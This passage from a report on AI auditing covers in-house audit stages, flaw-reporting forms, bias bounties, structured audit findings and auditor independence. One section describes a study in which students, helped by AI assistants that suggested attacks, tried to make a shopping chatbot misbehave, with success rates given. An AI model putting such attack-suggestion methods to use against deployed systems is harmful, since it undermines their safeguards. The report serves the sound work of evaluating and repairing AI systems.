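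### Put both professions on one process

An in-house audit can bring engineers in much earlier, before a product reaches the public. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them at Google, set out a process with five stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team states what the system is for and which principles it should meet; auditors consider whom it could harm |
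| Mapping | Auditors record who is responsible for what, interview the engineers, and start a list of possible failures |
| Collecting documents | Engineers supply descriptions of the model and its data; auditors check for gaps |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail and rank the risks |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers write a plan for reducing the risks |

The list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method aerospace engineers use. The team works through how a design could fail and what each failure would lead to. Auditors then rank each risk as high, medium or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the system fails in tests, and severity from interviews and a study of the system's social effects.

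Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two invented products. One is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A missed case may lead to a child's death, and a false alarm may separate a family needlessly. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, which could fail for some autistic people or people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The booth might fail far more often than the screening tool, but its failures matter much less.

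Ranking risks this way makes people discuss priorities before they have a particular finding to defend. That could have helped the four practitioners described earlier, who disagreed about whether to start with the most common failures or the most severe. But a rare, severe failure and a common, minor one could both be ranked "medium", and somebody would still have to judge which to fix first.

The joint plan at the end is probably the most useful part for repairs. For the photo booth, the team could retrain the model on more varied faces or leave the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on. The second option doesn't require diagnosing the model. Someone working alone might miss it, because an auditor might not know that the trigger is easy to switch off and an engineer might think only of the model.

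Raji and colleagues expect engineers using their framework to ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be. They suggest borrowing the idea of a tolerable level of risk from safety engineering, but they don't propose a figure. Before the pymetrics audit started, the auditors and the company had agreed on how close it had to be.

The process also takes time. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which may not appeal to a team working to a launch date. The pymetrics auditors adapted the stages of the process for their own work, so people outside Google can use it. But Raji and colleagues apply it only to two hypothetical products, and they don't test whether teams that follow it fix more problems than teams that don't.

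### Report the details that engineers need

Researchers and customers find many faults outside formal audits. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting such flaws to AI developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Developers said that they need to know more than a model's name to repair a fault. A report about "Claude", for example, could concern any of several versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Developers also need to know the version, how the user reached the model, and where the user was, because laws differ by location. Most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box.

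Engineers need steps for reproducing a fault found in an audit. For a language model, these should include the exact prompt and the number of attempts, since the same prompt can produce different answers. If the auditor reports that the model gave dangerous advice in 7 of 20 attempts, and not just that it gave dangerous advice, the engineer can work out how many times to repeat the test after a repair.

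Long forms help the recipients of reports but discourage people from writing them. The shortest form in the survey had seven fields and the longest had 53. Longpre and colleagues built their own form, FLARE-AI, which has between 17 and 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The answers to a few early questions determine which other fields appear. The reporter can then send the same report to several developers and databases at once, which is useful when a flaw affects many models.

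Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues changed the design in response to their feedback. This is a reasonable test of whether people can fill in the form. The claim that FLARE-AI will speed up repairs has been argued but not tested. Testing it would require comparing how long developers took to fix flaws reported through the new form and through the old ones.

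*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would automatically pass reports on to subscribers, so that a researcher wouldn't have to guess who else needs to know. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

A good report form helps only if the company has a channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that did address AI usually accepted reports about stolen data or copied models, but often refused reports about harmful or invented answers. Yet most of the public incidents they examined concerned harmful content. Someone who noticed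 that a chatbot gave worse advice to women might therefore find that the company accepted only reports about hacking.

### Pay outsiders to look for bias

Software companies have long offered "bug bounties", payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Research cited by Piao and colleagues found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less money than a company's own security work. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most AI auditing practices, but it comes from security flaws such as leaked passwords, which engineers can confirm more easily than unfairness in a model.

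Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photos seemed to focus on white faces and cut out Black ones. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the company said it had tested the software for bias before using it. Users posted their own test images, compared results and challenged each other's explanations. In 2021, Twitter launched an "algorithmic bias bounty", which invited the public to search the cropping algorithm for harmful biases. OpenAI later took inspiration from the bounty for a contest to find problems in ChatGPT's answers.

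The cropping case suggests that outsiders are worth asking because they use a product in ways its developers didn't foresee. It also points to a drawback of private reporting forms. Twitter's users worked in public, so they could correct and extend each other's tests, which people filling in confidential forms can't do. But public reports give the company no time to fix a fault before others exploit it. This usually matters less for bias than for security holes, so companies could reasonably allow more public discussion of bias.

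A company that runs a bounty still has to make sense of the reports it receives. The practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed found it hard to recruit people with the right experience for a particular product. They also struggled to guide participants without steering them towards the problems the company already knew about.

### Let AI do some of the searching and writing

Companies can also use AI to help auditors find and describe faults. Park and colleagues tested this in 2026 by asking 71 students to make a shopping chatbot misbehave. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI assistants. The first assistant suggested attacks, the second flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted a report. About half the students began with the assistants.

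On average, 4.0% of a student's attacks succeeded without help and 14.2% succeeded with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Students also used more strategies with help, averaging 3.3 instead of 2.5.

The true improvement may be smaller, because the students judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. When they had help, they could see the second assistant's assessment, which may have influenced them. That assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. When it flagged something, the students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time.

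The students were even less critical of the AI's draft reports, submitting 150 of the 160 without changes. One admitted that "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The typical report grew from 16 words to 52. A longer report with a clear explanation looks more useful to an engineer, but if the auditor hasn't checked it, the engineer may spend days investigating an AI's guess.

The chatbot and the assistants testing it also ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they might have the same blind spots.

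Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail. The practitioners wanted to replay attacks after a repair and to know when the assistants' list of attacks was last updated. One warned that AI-written prompts can "converge upon averages". Park and colleagues recommend saving each successful attack as a test for later versions, along with the versions of the chatbot and the assistants. Otherwise a company might update the assistant that flags failures, see fewer failures, and think the chatbot had improved.

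Only four practitioners reviewed the findings, and they did not repair any faults. The study therefore gives some evidence that AI can help inexperienced auditors find more faults, but no evidence that it helps engineers repair them.

### Rewrite the finding so that an engineer can use it

Before an auditor finishes a report, the engineers should check the draft for factual errors, such as testing an old version or misreading a column in the data. The company then needs to name the person responsible for the repair, set a date, and agree with the auditor on a re-test. Raji and colleagues' record of who worked on what would help identify that person, and *Comprehension Audits* makes a named executive responsible after a failed audit. The evidence that such steps help is mostly indirect. Recruitment companies gave the UK's Information Commissioner's Office 9.0 out of 10 for reducing risks through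 its audits, but that score measures satisfaction, not repairs.

The invented hiring tool shows what these steps could add. An auditor who had only calculated selection rates might write:

> The tool's impact ratio for group B is 0.76, which is below 0.8. The company should find the cause and reduce the disparity.

This is accurate, but an engineer can't tell from it which version to examine, how certain the result is, where to start or when to stop. Suppose the auditor shares the draft, and the engineers respond with the test described earlier, resubmitting the applications without employment gaps. The finding could then look like this:

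| Part of the finding | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | An impact ratio of at least 0.8, which the company accepted in writing before the audit |
| Version | Version 2.3 of the tool, with the cut-off score used in the March round |
| Measured gap | The tool selected 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 19 of 50 from group B. The ratio is 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.11, so chance could explain it |
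| Severity | Medium: about six people from group B may miss an interview in each round |
| Suspected causes | A penalty for employment gaps. Without the gaps, the ratio rises to 0.92. Nobody has yet checked the advertisements or the application form |
| Test cases | The applications whose result changed when the engineers removed the gaps, with instructions for repeating the test |
| Owner and date | The head of hiring software, who will send the auditor a repair plan within 30 days |
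| Condition for closure | Someone outside the repair team compares the old and new versions on the next six rounds of applicants. The new version must meet all four tests below |

The four tests are:

1. The new version's impact ratio is at least 0.8.
2. It selects significantly more applicants from group B than the old version does.
3. Removing employment gaps from the applications changes almost none of its decisions.
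4. Interviewers see no clear drop in the quality of the people it selects.

The engineers can run the third test on the day they finish the repair, because it doesn't depend on a large sample. They can't run the others until there have been about 300 applicants from group B and 1,200 from group A. Even with that many, a repair that did nothing would reach a ratio of 0.8 by chance about one time in four, so the first test isn't enough without the second.

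It would be a mistake here for the auditor to demand more, such as a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 0.8. Even if the repair raised the true ratio to 0.92, as the engineers' test suggests it could, it would fail this stricter condition more than 40% of the time. The company would then have to keep working on a repair that had succeeded.

The row on suspected causes also makes it easier to act before the numbers are conclusive. The engineers have shown directly that the penalty changed some applicants' results, so they can ask whether employment gaps are relevant to the job and remove the penalty if the gaps are not.

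The auditor couldn't have written that row alone, because only the engineers could resubmit the applications. The extra work might take the engineers a day or two. Nobody has shown that findings in this form lead to more repairs, but a company with many findings could test this by giving some teams the short version and others the long one.

### How close is too close?

The main objection to these practices is that auditors who work closely with engineers may lose their independence. They may come to see the system as the engineers do, or soften a finding to spare people they like. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that in-house auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit and warn against audits that only protect its reputation. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard such audits as credible. Ojewale and colleagues mention the risk of "audit washing", in which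 an audit gives false assurance about a harmful system.

Auditors' financial dependence on clients may also weaken audits. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares the Northeastern researchers' audit of pymetrics with the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue. ORCAA examined only the documents for one of HireVue's assessments, not its data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. Both companies paid for their audits, but the Northeastern researchers had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on clients. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between the audits, though two cases can't prove it.

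Brookings also points out that bad audits have fewer consequences in AI than in finance. An accounting firm loses trust if a client goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit. A company with a discriminatory algorithm probably won't fail, and the people it rejects may never find out why.

The pymetrics auditors took several precautions. Their university received the money for the audit as a grant, before they delivered any results. They published the contract and the budget, and kept the right to publish criticism. They also kept their tests secret, and didn't explain why they asked for more data or needed help running the company's code.

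Brookings recommends similar safeguards, along with government oversight, legal liability for auditors and a ban on other business between the auditor and the company. Payment in advance stops a company from withholding money after a bad result, but an auditor may still hope for another contract next year. That hope would matter much less if a government chose the auditor, one of the options Lam and colleagues list.

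The auditors remained somewhat close to pymetrics. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, although according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors also assumed that the company was acting in good faith, although Brookings advises auditors not to assume this. For example, pymetrics picked the sample of recent projects, five of them at random. The auditors could have guarded against a dishonest choice by asking for a list of all recent projects and drawing the sample themselves.

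Lam and colleagues suggest another way to keep auditors independent, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks whether it ran them properly. They argue that auditors who run their own tests may be poor judges of how rigorous those tests were. This is true, but a company that runs the tests can choose flattering ones, and Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. The auditor may also be unable to check the underlying data, as Guidehouse found at Meta. An auditor who relies on the company's tests should repeat at least a few on data that the company didn't choose.

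Secrecy has a drawback too, because engineers can't point out a mistake in a test they don't know about. Auditors can limit this problem by keeping the tests secret only until they have the results, then showing the engineers everything. If the engineers find a real mistake, the auditors correct it and record the change in the report, so that readers can judge whether the company talked the auditors out of a valid finding.

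In the hiring case, the auditor can keep most of her independence while explaining her calculation, handing over the failed cases and discussing what would count as a fair re-test. She should decide for herself whether the repair has passed, and leave the design of the new model to the engineers so that she isn't judging her own work.
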